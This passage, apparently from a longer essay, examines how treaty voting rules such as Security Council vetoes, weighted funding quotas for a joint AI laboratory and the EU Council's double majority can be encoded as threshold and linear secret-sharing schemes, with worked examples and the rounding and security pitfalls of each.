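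A two-thirds majority of votes cast means at least twice as many yes votes as no votes, and encoding it takes three shares per member. A yes vote releases three shares, an abstention two and a no vote none. The quota is 2n shares for n members, or 14 for seven. Four yes votes, two no votes and one abstention release exactly 14, while four yes votes and three no votes release only 12. If all seven members abstain, they also release 14 shares and open the lock for a motion that nobody supported, so the drafters would have to require at least one yes vote as well.

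Weighted votes work the same way. If the six-member charter decided funding by a majority of votes cast, each member would receive two shares per vote, and the quota would be 101. Suppose B and D vote yes with 32 votes, C, E and F vote no with 28, and A abstains with 40. B and D release both shares for each of their votes, which makes 64, and A releases one share for each of its votes, which makes 40. The total of 104 meets the quota.

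The Security Council's rule requires two kinds of share that are not interchangeable. The dealer again splits the key into two random numbers. All fifteen members receive yes shares in the first number, and any nine of these recover it. The dealer splits the second number into five random parts and gives one to each permanent member as its non-objection share. Recovering the key takes nine yes shares and all five non-objection shares. A permanent member releases both of its shares to vote yes, only the non-objection share to abstain, and neither to vote no. Elected members don't need non-objection shares, because their abstentions and no votes have the same effect.

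The members would have released eleven yes shares and five non-objection shares on resolution 2504, and the lock would have opened. The eleven supporters would have had only 17 of the required 39 points under the Council weights worked out earlier, which ignore abstentions.

In practice, these methods are weak because members cannot take back a released share. In the body of seven, three yes votes, three no votes and one abstention release 7 shares, and the motion fails. Whoever collected those shares needs only one more, which a member who voted no might supply a month later by abstaining on an unrelated motion. To prevent this, the members would have to replace their shares after every failed vote, or use a method such as joint signing, in which each contribution is valid for only one decision.

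### Absent members

However the shares are distributed, an absent member counts as an opponent. If the others can open the lock while a member is away, they can also open it when that member is present and votes no, because they can ignore whatever it contributes. A treaty therefore cannot use key shares to enforce a rule under which a member's objection blocks a motion but its absence does not. More generally, no type of ballot can be worse for a motion than absence.

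The encoding above would have blocked resolutions that the Security Council adopted. In December 1973, the Council adopted resolution 344, on a proposed Middle East conference, with ten votes in favour. Sievers and Daws note that four permanent members abstained and China did not participate. The resolution would have failed because China's non-objection share would have been missing. The Council's resolutions on Korea in June and July 1950 would also have failed, because the Soviet Union was boycotting the meetings.

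In the weighted funding vote above, the same thing happens if A stays away instead of abstaining. B and D have more votes than C, E and F, but they release only 64 of the 101 shares needed, so A's absence has the same effect as 40 votes against.

A member could deposit its non-objection share with an agent, perhaps the laboratory's secretariat, and tell the agent to release it unless the member objects by a deadline. Silence would then count as consent. But the member's veto would depend on the agent's promise instead of on cryptography, because the agent could release the share despite an objection or claim that the objection arrived late. Someone could also cut the member's communications until the deadline had passed.

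If silence counts as refusal, a member that is in a domestic crisis or has lost its shares may hold up decisions that most members support. That risk is probably worth accepting for releasing weights, which nobody can undo. For funding or staffing, the delays could paralyse the laboratory, and there is less reason to put those decisions under a cryptographic lock.

### Schemes with negative votes

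Some cryptographers have nevertheless designed schemes with a form of "no" vote. In his 1989 paper *How to Say "No"*, Albrecht Beutelspacher used projective geometry to construct threshold schemes in which a large enough minority can stop everyone else from recovering the secret. In 1994, Carlo Blundo and three colleagues adapted Shamir's scheme to a more general version of this problem, using tools from the theory of error-correcting codes.

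In a typical scheme with negative votes, each member has a yes share and a no share, and enters one of them into a device that combines the shares. The device recovers the secret if it receives enough yes shares and not too many no shares. This is compatible with the proof only under the assumption that all members use the device and none of them combine their shares anywhere else.

The earlier example of a line with secret 7 and shares 10, 13 and 16 shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose a device requires all three shares, although any two are enough, and stops unless they lie on one line. The third holder can object by entering a false number, say 5 instead of 16. The device then stops because 10, 13 and 5 do not lie on a line. But the first two holders can meet elsewhere, draw the line through 10 and 13 and read off 7 without the third holder's knowledge.

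They could do this even without knowing who had objected. Working modulo 17, they would get 7, 4 and 12 from the three possible pairs of numbers, and could try each result on the encrypted file. *Yes and No Secret Sharing with Hidden Access Structures* (2022), a US patent application, describes how, when everyone knows the threshold, the other members can try combinations of shares until they find one with only yes shares. With nine founders and a threshold of six, as in Forethought's plan, there are at most 84 combinations to try.

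The patent application addresses this by keeping the access structure secret. Each member receives a yes share and a no share that the others cannot tell apart. In its worked example, every member of one group must contribute their yes share, and only the dealer knows who is in the group. The dealer assigns a vector to each share, using 2n independent vectors for the n members. The target vector is the sum of the vectors for the group's yes shares. Members can recover the secret only if they can combine their contributed vectors into this target, which requires every yes share from the group.

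In this design, a group member blocks recovery by not entering its yes share, whether it enters a no share instead or does not take part at all. The no share does not cancel anything and only keeps the other members from knowing who refused. The application presents this deniability as protection against retaliation. It would be of little use in a treaty, because governments are unlikely to ratify a voting rule that hides which members' votes count.

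A negative vote binds the members only if they cannot recover the key without the device. The dealer could ensure this by giving the device a share that every coalition needs, which the device would release only when the ballots satisfied the treaty. The members would then rely on the device to apply the rule, so it could just as well be a program that counts ordinary ballots, or a joint computation like the one in *Privocracy* (2026), which tallies weighted votes while keeping each ballot secret.

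## Quorums weighted by contribution

Suppose the six members' votes reflect their contributions, and one key releases the money for a training run once members with 65 of the 100 votes agree. All shares count equally in Shamir's scheme, so the simplest way to give A eight times the weight of F is to give A eight times as many shares.

### One share for each vote

A member can hold several ordinary shares, called *virtual shares*, to represent its weight. For the funding rule, the dealer makes 100 shares, any 65 of which recover the key, and gives A 40 of them, B 20, C 15, D 12, E 8 and F 5. A, B and F together hold 65 and can recover the key. A, C and E hold 63 and learn nothing about it. Farràs and Guiot, in *Revisiting Beimel-Weinreb Weighted Threshold Secret Sharing Schemes* (2025), credit the idea to the 1979 paper in which Shamir introduced the scheme.

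For a 256-bit key, A's 40 shares take up 1,280 bytes, and all 100 take up 3,200. If the treaty states the quota as a fraction, the dealer has to round it up to a whole number of shares. A quota of two-thirds of 100 votes requires 67 shares, because a coalition with 66 falls short.

Virtual shares also make partial theft possible. B, C, D, E and F hold 60 shares between them, so they need only 5 of A's 40 to get around its veto. A should therefore guard its shares as a single secret rather than divide them among ministries.

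### The same rule with fifteen shares

The six members could use far fewer shares. If A holds 6, B 3, C and D 2 each, and E and F 1 each, and any 10 of these 15 shares recover the key, the same 21 coalitions win as before. Checking the minimal winning coalitions and the largest losing ones is enough to verify this.

| Minimal winning coalition | Votes | Shares | Largest losing coalition | Votes | Shares |
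|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 75 | 11 | ACE | 63 | 9 |
| ABD | 72 | 11 | AB | 60 | 9 |
| ABE | 68 | 10 | ACF | 60 | 9 |
| ACEF | 68 | 10 | ADE | 60 | 9 |
| ACD | 67 | 10 | BCDEF | 60 | 9 |
| ABF | 65 | 10 | ADF | 57 | 9 |
| ADEF | 65 | 10 | AEF | 53 | 8 |

No whole-number weights with a smaller total work. E and F need at least one share each, because adding either to the losing coalition AB makes it win. ACD wins but ACE and ADE lose, so D and C must each outweigh E, which takes at least 2 shares each. ABF wins and ADE loses, so B and F together must outweigh D and E together, which takes at least 4. ABF wins and BCDEF loses, so A must outweigh C, D and E together, which takes at least 6. The minimums for A (6), B and F together (4), C (2), D (2) and E (1) add up to 15.

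C's three extra votes over D never change the outcome under the funding rule, as the list of winning coalitions showed. C may still object to holding no more shares than D after paying for those votes.

Some weighted rules allow a scheme in which every member keeps a single share the size of the key, which Simmons would have called ideal. Hameed and Slinko work out exactly which rules these are, and the funding rule is not one of them. E and F can each complete a winning coalition with A and B, but A, E and F cannot act without B. In an ideal scheme, this would force E's and F's shares to carry the same information once A's share is known. Adding F to the losing coalition ACE would then change nothing, yet under the charter ACEF wins.

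### Careless rounding

Dividing all the votes by ten and rounding to the nearest whole number, with halves rounded up, gives A 4 shares, B and C 2 each, and D, E and F 1 each, with a quota of 7. Every coalition that should win still does, but so do three that should not. B, C, D, E and F together hold 7 shares, so A loses its veto. ACE and ACF also reach 7, although they have only 63 and 60 votes.

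Each member's rounding error is small, but the errors add up within a coalition. BCDEF should have exactly 6 shares after the division. Rounding adds half a share each to C and F and a fifth to E, and takes a fifth from D. The coalition therefore gains a whole share, while the quota rises by only half a share.

Changing the quota does not help, because ABD must win and ACE must lose, but both now have 7 shares. A quota of 8 would restore A's veto, but five of the seven minimal winning coalitions would fall short of it.

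Rounding the members' shares down and the quota up is safer, because no losing coalition can then reach the quota. But A would get 4 shares, B 2, C and D 1 each, and E and F none, with the quota still at 7, so A, B, E and F could no longer fund a training run with their 73 votes. Finer rounding reduces this kind of error. Farràs and Guiot prove that if the weights are cut to c binary digits in the right way, a winning coalition can fail only if it exceeds the quota by less than a certain margin. For n members, that margin is n/2ᶜ times the quota rounded up to a power of two. With 50 members, ten digits give a margin of about 5 percent and sixteen give less than 0.1 percent.

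Fifty members can form about 10¹⁵ coalitions, too many to list, but a computer can check a proposed reduction exactly. It adds the members one at a time and records the most and the fewest votes a coalition can have for each possible number of shares. The 15-share version is exact because no coalition with 9 shares or fewer has more than 63 votes, and every coalition with 10 or more has at least 65. After the careless rounding, the same check finds coalitions with 7 shares and only 60 votes.

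### Exact schemes for very large weights

Virtual shares become unwieldy when weights run into the millions, as they do on some blockchains. On Aptos, for example, validators, the operators that keep the ledger, have weight in proportion to their stake, the currency they have put up. *Swiper* (Tonkikh and Freitas, 2023) uses a set of Aptos stakes in which 104 validators hold about 847 million units in total. At 32 bytes per unit, virtual shares would take up 27 gigabytes.

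Such weights cannot always be reduced without changing the rule. Farràs and Guiot cite a proof that n members never need whole-number weights above 2^(n log₂ n), with the exponent rounded up, and another that some rules need weights of roughly that size. This limit is 65,536 for six members and an 86-digit number for fifty.

In 2006, Amos Beimel and Enav Weinreb found an exact, perfectly secret scheme in which the size of the shares doesn't depend on the size of the weights. They write the weights in binary, express their addition as a formula of "ands" and "ors", and turn the formula into shares using Benaloh and Leichter's method. The shares grow as n to the power O(log n), which is faster than any fixed power of n but slower than an exponential. This is still the best general bound for perfect schemes. Much smaller shares may be possible, since the best proven minimum grows only as the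 square root of n.

A coalition that is a single vote short learns nothing in this scheme, so there is no gap to exploit. However, the construction uses sorting networks so large that Farràs and Guiot consider them impractical. Even if the exponent were exactly log₂ n, the bound for 50 members would be close to 4 billion, far more than the number of virtual shares any likely treaty would require.

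Some patterns of weights can be handled with fewer shares than votes. In an example from Farràs and Guiot, three members have 10 votes each, twenty-one have 1 vote each, and the quota is 20. One virtual share per vote would make 51 shares. The dealer can instead split the key into five shares, any two of which recover it, and give one to each large member. The dealer then splits each of the other two among the small members, so that any ten small members can recover the first and any twenty can recover both. This takes 45 shares, and each large member holds one instead of ten.

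### Ramp schemes and what happens in the gap

*Cryptography with Weights* (Garg, Jain and colleagues, 2023) gets much shorter shares by replacing the single quota with two thresholds, in what is called a *ramp scheme*. Coalitions with weight at or above the upper threshold can recover the key, and those at or below the lower threshold learn practically nothing. Coalitions in between have neither guarantee.

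Their method uses the Chinese remainder theorem. If no two divisors share a factor greater than 1, the remainders they leave uniquely determine any number smaller than their product. To share the secret 7 modulo 17, a dealer adds a random multiple of 17, at most 68. If the dealer adds 68, the result is 75. The dealer divides 75 by 9, 10 and 11 and gives the three holders the remainders 3, 5 and 9. The first two holders can recover 75 because it is the only number below 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 9 and 5 when divided by 10. They then divide 75 by 17, and the remainder is the secret, 7.

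Working alone, the first holder knows only that the number is 3, 12, 21 or another in that series up to 84. Those ten candidates give only ten of the seventeen possible secrets, so the holder can rule out the other seven. In a real scheme, the dealer adds a random multiple from a much larger range, so that a small coalition's remainders fit every secret almost equally well. But a larger number takes more remainders to recover, which widens the gap between the two thresholds.

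A member with weight w gets a divisor of about w bits, so its share is also about w bits long. With virtual shares and a 128-bit key, each unit of weight would add 128 bits. The shorter shares also reduce the work of joint decryption, where a member's work is its weight plus a fixed overhead rather than the product of the two.

For a 128-bit key and a leak of no more than about 2⁻¹²⁸, the thresholds must be at least about 256 units of weight apart, but the charter has only 100 votes. The members can solve this by multiplying all the weights and both thresholds by the same factor, which leaves the voting rule unchanged. The required gap stays at about 256 units, so it becomes a smaller fraction of the total weight, but the shares get larger.

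| Factor | Total weight | Gap as a fraction of the total | Gap in charter votes | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 25.6% | 25.6 | 50 bytes |
| 100 | 10,000 | 2.6% | 2.6 | 500 bytes |
| 260 | 26,000 | 1.0% | 1.0 | 1,300 bytes |

With a factor of 10 and recovery at 65 votes, 21 of the charter's 43 losing coalitions fall inside the gap. Garg and colleagues write that such coalitions "may learn partial information about the secret", but the leak is more serious than that wording suggests. ACE is two votes short, so its remainders leave only about 20 bits of the dealer's number undetermined, and it could try the million or so candidates almost instantly. BCDEF is five votes short and would have to try about 10¹⁵. That is a large search, but it is within reach of five governments that run an AI laboratory together, and A would lose its veto.

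At a factor of 260, the gap is about one vote wide and contains no losing coalition, but A's share is twice as long as 40 virtual shares of the same 128-bit key, which take 640 bytes. The ramp scheme therefore saves no space if the treaty requires an exact quota and distributes only 100 votes. It works far better with Aptos's 847 million units, where a gap of 256 is a negligible fraction of the total.

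The members could instead place the gap above the quota. With a factor of 10, losing coalitions, which have at most 64 votes, would learn nothing useful about the key, and coalitions with at least 90 votes would be guaranteed to recover it. But only three coalitions have that many votes: all six members, everyone except E, and everyone except F. States might accept that for releasing model weights, where a refusal does less harm than a leak. It would make little sense for funding, because A, B and C together have 75 votes but might still be unable to pay for a training run.

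### Swiper and the promise to vote first

Swiper, Tonkikh and Freitas's program, shrinks the weights, which changes the voting rule. It replaces each weight with a small number of "tickets", each standing for one virtual share. The tickets must satisfy a condition, for example, that any group with less than a third of the weight gets less than half of the tickets. With those two fractions, the total never needs to exceed four-thirds of the number of members, rounded up, or 67 tickets for 50 members, however large the weights are.

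To find such an allocation, Swiper multiplies each weight by a common factor, adds a constant, and rounds down. It looks for a small factor at which the condition still holds. The calculation involves no randomness, so states that distrust one another can each check the result by running it themselves and getting the same answer.

Tonkikh and Freitas call the resulting access structure "blunt". Dishonest members with less than a third of the weight cannot recover the key alone, and the honest members can always recover it without them. Whether any other coalition can recover it depends on the ticket allocation. For the charter, the smallest allocation that meets the condition gives A one ticket and everyone else none, so A would hold the whole key. The condition allows this because it applies only to groups with less than a third of the votes, and A has 40 percent.

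Holding a vote before the key is used restores the exact rule. A member that wants to use the key first announces its vote but withholds its shares. Honest members release their shares only after they have received votes with enough total weight. If the dishonest members cannot recover the key alone, the key cannot be used until the quota is met, and the honest members can always use it after that.

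Swiper's approach relies on enough members being honest, because the cryptography doesn't stop a coalition that holds enough tickets from skipping the vote. Even with better-chosen fractions, the blunt construction requires the dishonest members to have less than half of the total weight, but the charter must keep out BCDEF, which has 60 votes. Assuming honesty may be reasonable for a hundred validators who mostly don't know one another and lose money if the blockchain fails. In a joint laboratory, the members want the lock because one of them, possibly the largest, might ignore a vote. Swiper's approach would therefore be a poor choice for locking model weights.

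### Short shares with a public file

The newest schemes enforce the voting rule exactly but give up perfect secrecy. A coalition that falls short of the quorum could find the key with unlimited computing power, but not with any realistic amount. States lose little, because the encryption on the model weights already assumes that attackers have limited computing power.

In Farràs and Guiot's scheme, each member keeps one short share and the dealer publishes a file that lets an authorized coalition compute the key by adding its members' weights in binary. In the 15-share version of the funding rule, A's weight of 6 becomes 4 + 2 and B's weight of 3 becomes 2 + 1. The dealer also adds 4 + 2 to every coalition's total, which raises the quota from 10 to 16, a power of two.

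In ACEF, E and F have a one each, and together these unlock a two. Adding A's two, C's two and the dealer's two makes four twos, which unlock two fours. Adding A's four and the dealer's four makes four fours, which unlock two eights, and these unlock the key. BCDEF has three ones, which unlock only one two. That gives it five twos in total, which unlock two fours. With the dealer's four it has three fours, which unlock only one eight, so BCDEF cannot unlock the key.

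The file grows with the square of the number of members but only with the logarithm of the quota. For 50 members and a quota of a billion, it would take about a megabyte, leaving aside constant factors, and an authorized coalition would need to download only about one-fiftieth of it. But the shares can do little except rebuild the key because, as Garg and colleagues point out, computational schemes of this type destroy the algebraic structure that joint decryption and joint signing rely on.

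*Weighted Cryptography with Weight-Independent Complexity* (Goel, Sasmal and Wang, 2026) restores part of that structure. Members can add shares of two secrets to get shares of their sum, and the complexity does not depend on the weights. But the scheme needs a trusted setup, which brings back the dealer that states are unlikely to agree on. The paper's weighted encryption and signature schemes are also secure only against "semi-honest" participants, who follow the protocol but try to learn more than they should from the messages they see. This guarantee does not cover a minority member that sends false messages to sabotage a decision. So although no coalition falls in a gap, the scheme is not yet suitable for states that suspect one another of cheating.

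### Aptos's rounded stakes

Aptos uses weighted shares every day to produce random numbers for the programs that run on it. It rounds each validator's stake down to a small weight and gives the validator that many shares of a common secret. Tomescu and Xiang say in *Roll with Move* that the random numbers are secure as long as adversaries control less than half of the stake.

The rounding leaves a gap, which Aptos Labs' *Module 0x1::randomness_config* makes explicit with separate settings for secrecy and reconstruction. Any set of validators with more than the reconstruction fraction of the total stake should be able to produce the random number, but a set with the secrecy fraction or less should not.

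In Tonkikh and Freitas's figures, Swiper cuts Aptos's 847 million units of stake to 27 tickets under the one-third and one-half condition, so at least 77 of the 104 validators get none. Stricter conditions require more tickets. It takes 98 to ensure that every group with over half of the stake has more tickets than any group with less than a third, and 437 if the fractions are three-quarters and two-thirds. The validators without tickets own little of the stake, and the network works without them, but a state that had joined a treaty organisation, paid its contribution and received no share of the key would probably object.

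Validators whose combined stake falls in Aptos's gap might be able to compute a random number early and, for example, bet on a lottery knowing the result. This fraud would affect only the numbers they computed, and they would have to collude again for later ones. A similar gap in the charter, between one-half and two-thirds of the votes, would include the coalition BCDEF, which has 60 votes. If those five members recovered the key to a model's weights once, they could copy the weights and keep them permanently.

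Aptos has also built a system in which users encrypt their transactions and only validators with enough combined stake can decrypt them. Two consultants spent four weeks reviewing its code for zkSecurity's *Audit of Aptos Encrypted Mempool*. The system is closer to what a joint laboratory would need, but a transaction normally stays secret only briefly before it becomes public, while model weights would have to stay secret for years.

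### What a laboratory with 5 to 50 members needs

Ordinary virtual shares are enough for a laboratory of this size, so it does not need the methods designed for large weights. Suppose 50 members divide 10,000 votes, so that the treaty can state contributions to a hundredth of a percent. The shares of a 256-bit key take up 320 kilobytes in total, of which a member with a fifth of the votes stores 64. With a quota of 6,500, even a simple recovery method needs only about 42 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in seconds. A coalition with 6,499 votes, one short of the quota, learns nothing about the key.

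An exact reduction of the weights might still be worthwhile if members keep their shares on smart cards or paper, where 15 are easier to handle than 100, or if each share adds work to joint signing. Otherwise, one share per vote has the advantage that any delegation can check the number of shares against the treaty.

Contributions in dollars produce very large weights, but the members can reduce them before anyone generates a key. If they pay in 20 billion dollars, the treaty can grant one vote for every 2 million and set a rule for the remainder. This rounding can change which coalitions win, just as the engineer's division by ten did, but the governments can see the result and argue about it while they are still negotiating.

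## Double majorities and other rules with several criteria

The funding rule has a single quota, but the charter's deployment rule requires both 65 votes and the support of four of the six members. Treaties often combine criteria so that neither a few large members nor many small ones can decide alone.

Giving members several shares of one Shamir scheme doesn't always work for such rules. Binu and Sreekumar (2014), in *Efficient Multi Secret Sharing with Generalized Access Structures*, mention a proof by Benaloh and Leichter that some access structures can't be implemented this way. The charter's transfer rule, which failed the trade test, defines one such structure. The dealer can instead set up a separate scheme for each criterion and join the schemes.

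### Joining criteria with "and" and "or"

If a decision must meet two criteria, the dealer splits the key into two random parts that add up to it and shares each part under its own criterion, as in the encoding of the Security Council's rule above. For deployment, the dealer shares the first part under the 15-share version of the 65-vote rule and splits the second into six Shamir shares, one per member, any four of which recover it. A, B and C have enough votes to recover the first part but hold only three shares of the second, so they cannot recover the key.

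A, B and C learn nothing about the key from the first part because the dealer drew it at random. For every possible key, exactly one value of the second part would fit. If the dealer instead cut a 256-bit key into two 128-bit halves, a coalition that met only one criterion would know half of the key.

Each part also needs its own random coefficients. Suppose a rule requires two of A, B and C, and also two of A, D and E. The dealer splits the secret 7 into 3 and 4 and draws a line for each part, but uses the slope 5 for both. A receives the heights at x = 1, which are 8 on the first line and 9 on the second. B receives 13, the first line's height at x = 2. From 8 and 13, A and B work out the slope, 5, and the first part, 3. They then subtract 5 from A's 9 to get the second part, 4, and recover the secret without D or E.

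If meeting either of two criteria is enough, the dealer shares the whole key twice, once under each criterion, with fresh random numbers each time. For example, the charter might let the other five members overrule A on funding if they all agree. The dealer would share the funding key among all six members with the 15 shares from before, then split the same key into five random numbers that add up to it, one each for B, C, D, E and F. B, C, D and E together would hold 8 of the 10 ordinary shares they need and four of the five numbers. As in the crude method, combining these incomplete sets would not help them.

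In both cases, the total number of shares is the sum of the shares for each part of the rule. The funding rule takes 20 shares with the overruling clause, and the deployment rule takes 15 + 6 = 21. Of those 21, A holds 7, B holds 4, C and D hold 3 each, and E and F hold 2 each. Rules with more layers work the same way. Benaloh and Leichter's method, as Binu and Sreekumar describe it, expresses the whole rule as a formula and uses it as a template for splitting the secret.

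Two formulas with the same winning coalitions can require very different numbers of shares. The list of winning coalitions showed that the deployment rule is equivalent to requiring A and any three other members. The dealer can therefore give one part of the key to A and split the other part into five shares, any three of which recover that part. This takes six shares, one per member, and no scheme could use fewer, because every member's consent matters to some coalition. Even the weighted version of the rule, with 3 votes for A and 1 for each other member, takes eight shares.

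The shorter encoding is harder to compare with the treaty because the 65-vote threshold does not appear in it. It also depends on the current contributions. If one vote moved from D to B, A, D, E and F would have only 64 votes and could no longer deploy a model under the treaty. They could still do so with either the 21-share or the six-share encoding until the dealer issued new shares.

### Linear secret sharing as a matrix

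All of these constructions use *linear secret sharing*, in which each share is a linear combination of the secret and random numbers, and a linear combination of the shares recovers the secret. A matrix can describe any such scheme. Mauricio Karchmer and Avi Wigderson introduced this description in 1993 under the name *monotone span program*.

Kim, Kwon and Lee (2021) describe how a linear scheme works in *Linear Secret-Sharing Schemes for k-uniform access structures*. The dealer lists the key, followed by random numbers. Each row of a matrix belongs to one member and specifies how many times to count each number on the list. The total is a share for that member, so a member with several rows gets several shares. A coalition is authorized exactly when some combination of its rows equals a *target vector*, usually (1, 0, …, 0), which stands for the key once and none of the random numbers.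 *Strongly Multiplicative and 3-Multiplicative Linear Secret Sharing Schemes* (2008) points out that this target can always be used, because a suitable change of coordinates produces it without changing which coalitions are authorized.

For the six-share version of the deployment rule, the list is k, r, a and b, where k is the key and the others are random. A's row is (0, 1, 0, 0), so A's share is r. The other five members are numbered x = 1 to 5. Member x has the row (1, −1, x, x²) and so gets the share k − r + ax + bx². The last column shows the shares modulo 17 for k = 7, r = 5, a = 4 and b = 3.

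| Member | Row | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1, 0, 0) | r | 5 |
| B | (1, −1, 1, 1) | k − r + a + b | 9 |
| C | (1, −1, 2, 4) | k − r + 2a + 4b | 5 |
| D | (1, −1, 3, 9) | k − r + 3a + 9b | 7 |
| E | (1, −1, 4, 16) | k − r + 4a + 16b | 15 |
| F | (1, −1, 5, 25) | k − r + 5a + 25b | 12 |

A, B, C and D recover the key by multiplying their shares by 1, 3, −3 and 1 and adding the results. The same calculation gives 0 + 3 − 3 + 1 = 1 in the first column of the matrix and 1 − 3 + 3 − 1 = 0 in the second, and the last two columns also sum to 0. With the example shares, the result is 5 + 27 − 15 + 7 = 24, or 7 modulo 17. Other coalitions need other multipliers, such as 1, 10, −15 and 6 for A, D, E and F.

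The matrix also shows why B, C, D, E and F cannot act without A. Each of their rows begins with 1, −1, so the second entry in any combination of them is minus the first, and they can never get a 1 followed by a 0. They also learn nothing about the key, because all five of their shares would be the same if the key were 8 instead of 7 and A's number were 6 instead of 5. A with only two others also fails, because the last two columns cancel only if both of the others multiply their rows by zero. That leaves only A's row, which doesn't contain the key.

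Kim and colleagues give the general proof. If a coalition cannot reach the target, the dealer could have put any other key in the list and adjusted the random numbers so that the coalition's shares stayed the same. So in a linear scheme every coalition either recovers the key or learns nothing about it, whereas in a ramp scheme some coalitions learn partial information.

The deployment matrix contains no secrets, so the members could attach it to the treaty. A delegation could check it by testing only 21 coalitions. The ten minimal winning coalitions must reach the target, and the eleven maximal losing coalitions must not. The losing ones are BCDEF and the ten groups made up of A and two others.

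According to *Quantum secret sharing for general access structures*, the size of the matrix is at most proportional to that of the shortest formula made of thresholds, and can be exponentially smaller. A six-member body hardly needs the smaller matrix, but a larger body whose rule has no short formula might.

### The EU Council's qualified majority

Ministers from the 27 member states vote on laws in the Council of the European Union. They adopt about 80 percent of EU legislation by a double majority, according to the Council's *Qualified majority*. Under the treaty, a law needs the support of at least 55 percent of the states (15 of the 27), and those states must represent at least 65 percent of the EU's population. A blocking minority must include at least four states, "failing which the qualified majority shall be deemed attained".

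This last clause can be restated using only yes votes, which is necessary because key shares cannot be used to count votes against. An abstention counts as a vote against in the Council, so fewer than four opponents means at least 24 supporters. The whole rule becomes "15 states and 65 percent of the population, or 24 states", which compares only yes votes with fixed numbers.

To encode this rule, the dealer first splits the key into two random parts. Any 15 of 27 Shamir shares recover the first part, and shares weighted by population recover the second. The dealer then shares the whole key again, so that any 24 of another 27 shares recover it. Each state holds two ordinary shares as well as its population shares.

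The 24-state clause makes very little difference. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025) puts the population for voting in 2026 at 452,162,974 and the 65 percent threshold at 293,905,933. Germany and France, the two largest states, together have 33.65 percent of the population, so any 25 states meet the population criterion. The clause can therefore matter only when exactly three states are opposed. Of the 2,925 groups of three, 20 have more than 35 percent of the population. Thirteen consist of Germany, France and one of the next thirteen states by population, from Italy down to Bulgaria. The clause therefore turns 20 of the roughly 134 million possible coalitions into winning ones.

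The dealer could handle these 20 coalitions separately by the crude method, splitting the key into 24 random numbers for each. That would take 480 numbers instead of 27. The list would also go out of date when the populations changed, whereas a 24-of-27 threshold doesn't depend on population.

Some Council votes follow other rules. If a proposal comes from neither the European Commission nor the EU's foreign policy chief, it needs 72 percent of the states, or 20 of 27, with 65 percent of the population. In some policy areas, only certain states vote, and the thresholds apply to those states and their population. For these votes, the treaty text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets the smallest possible blocking minority at the minimum number of states with more than 35 percent of the participating population, plus one. If voting is limited to the 21 euro states, Germany and France together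 have about 42 percent of the population, so a blocking minority needs at least three states instead of four. A proposal then passes with either 12 states and 65 percent of the population, or 19 states. Each of these rules has its own access structure and needs its own key.

### The cost of exact population weights

The population criterion accounts for nearly all the storage and computation that the Council's rule requires. With one virtual share per inhabitant and a 256-bit key, the shares would take up about 14 gigabytes, and Germany would have to store 2.7 gigabytes of that. The simple recovery method would need about two billion times as many multiplications as in the earlier example with a quota of 6,500.

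Smaller whole numbers can express the same criterion. In *Dimension of the Lisbon voting rules in the EU Council*, Sascha Kurz and Stefan Napel calculated the smallest exact weights for the EU's 28 member states in 2014, which had 507 million inhabitants. The weights add up to 29,265,662, about a seventeenth of the population, and Germany's alone is 4,659,052. The shares would still take up nearly a gigabyte.

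The Council publishes each state's share of the population rounded to two decimal places, and these percentages add up to exactly 100. A dealer could treat each hundredth of a percent as one share, which would make 10,000 shares with a quota of 6,500. The shares would take up only 320 kilobytes.

This would change the rule. Germany, France, Ireland and Luxembourg have 18.47, 15.18, 1.20 and 0.15 percent of the population, exactly 35 percent in total. The other 23 states would have 6,500 shares, enough to open the lock. But by the actual population figures, those 23 states fall 1,564 people short of the threshold, and they are one state too few to use the 24-state clause, so the treaty lets the four opponents block the decision. Kurz and Napel warn that even rounding populations to the nearest thousand, a common practice in research on the Council, produces a different set of winning coalitions.

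The Council's own threshold also has a tiny rounding problem. Sixty-five percent of 452,162,974 is 293,905,933.1, which the published threshold rounds down to 293,905,933. A coalition representing exactly that many people would meet the published figure but fall just short of 65 percent. Lawyers could settle such a case if it ever arose, but a dealer has to choose one number before issuing any shares.

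The schemes for very large weights described earlier avoid rounding. Goel and colleagues write that theirs extends to any rule that a compact circuit of "ands" and "ors" can express, which includes the Council's rule, but it still needs a trusted setup. A joint laboratory would probably do better to write the rounding into its treaty, so that the 10,000 shares match the agreed rule exactly.

### A high dimension and a small scheme

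Without the clause on blocking minorities, the Council's rule would have dimension at most two, because two weighted rules joined with "and", one for states and one for population, would express it. Kurz and Napel proved that the clause raised the dimension to at least seven for the 28-member Council, even though it added only 10 coalitions to the 30,340,708 that already won.

Their argument uses trades in reverse, starting with losing coalitions. In the 2026 figures, for example, one losing coalition lacks Germany, France, Ireland and Luxembourg, and another lacks Italy, Spain, Poland and Romania. If the first gives Italy to the second in exchange for Ireland and Luxembourg, both win, because the first then has 24 states and the second has 22 states with 75 percent of the population. By the trade test, no weighted rule that passes these two winning coalitions can block both of the original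 ones. When rules are joined with "and", at least one of them must block each losing coalition, so at least two weighted rules are needed. Kurz and Napel found seven losing coalitions, any two of which allow such a trade, so each of the seven needs its own weighted rule.

They could not find an eighth by searching for such pairs. Kober and Weltge reached eight by also using triples. They chose fifteen losing coalitions, identified pairs and triples that no single weighted rule could block together, and proved that seven rules were too few to block all fifteen.

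Kurz and Napel could express the rule with 13,368 weighted rules but suspected that far fewer would be enough. Chen, Cheung and Ng (2019), in *An upper bound on the dimension of the voting system*, reduced the number to 24. Each of the ten coalitions that the clause added in 2014 includes all 22 of the smallest states, because any three states with more than 35 percent of the population came from the six largest. For each of these 22 states, Chen and colleagues made a copy of the population criterion in which that state counts for an extra 33.3 million people. This lifts any of the ten coalitions over the threshold, so they pass all 22 copies. A coalition that falls short on population and lacks one of the 22 states fails that state's copy.

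One coalition still passes every copy when it should fail. It consists of Germany, France and all 22 small states, with the other four states opposed. Another rule blocks it by requiring at least one of the United Kingdom, Italy, Spain or Poland. Together with the requirement for 16 of the 28 states, this brings the total to 24 rules.

The number of rules the construction needs is sensitive to the population figures. With those for 2016 to 2018, it needs 25. When Chen and colleagues removed the United Kingdom from the 2018 figures, their upper bound rose to 1,362, while the lower bound was eight. Just 13 states then belonged to every coalition that won only because of the clause, and 1,348 losing coalitions each needed a separate rule to exclude them. The exact dimension of the 27-member Council may be much lower than 1,362, but their method doesn't establish this.

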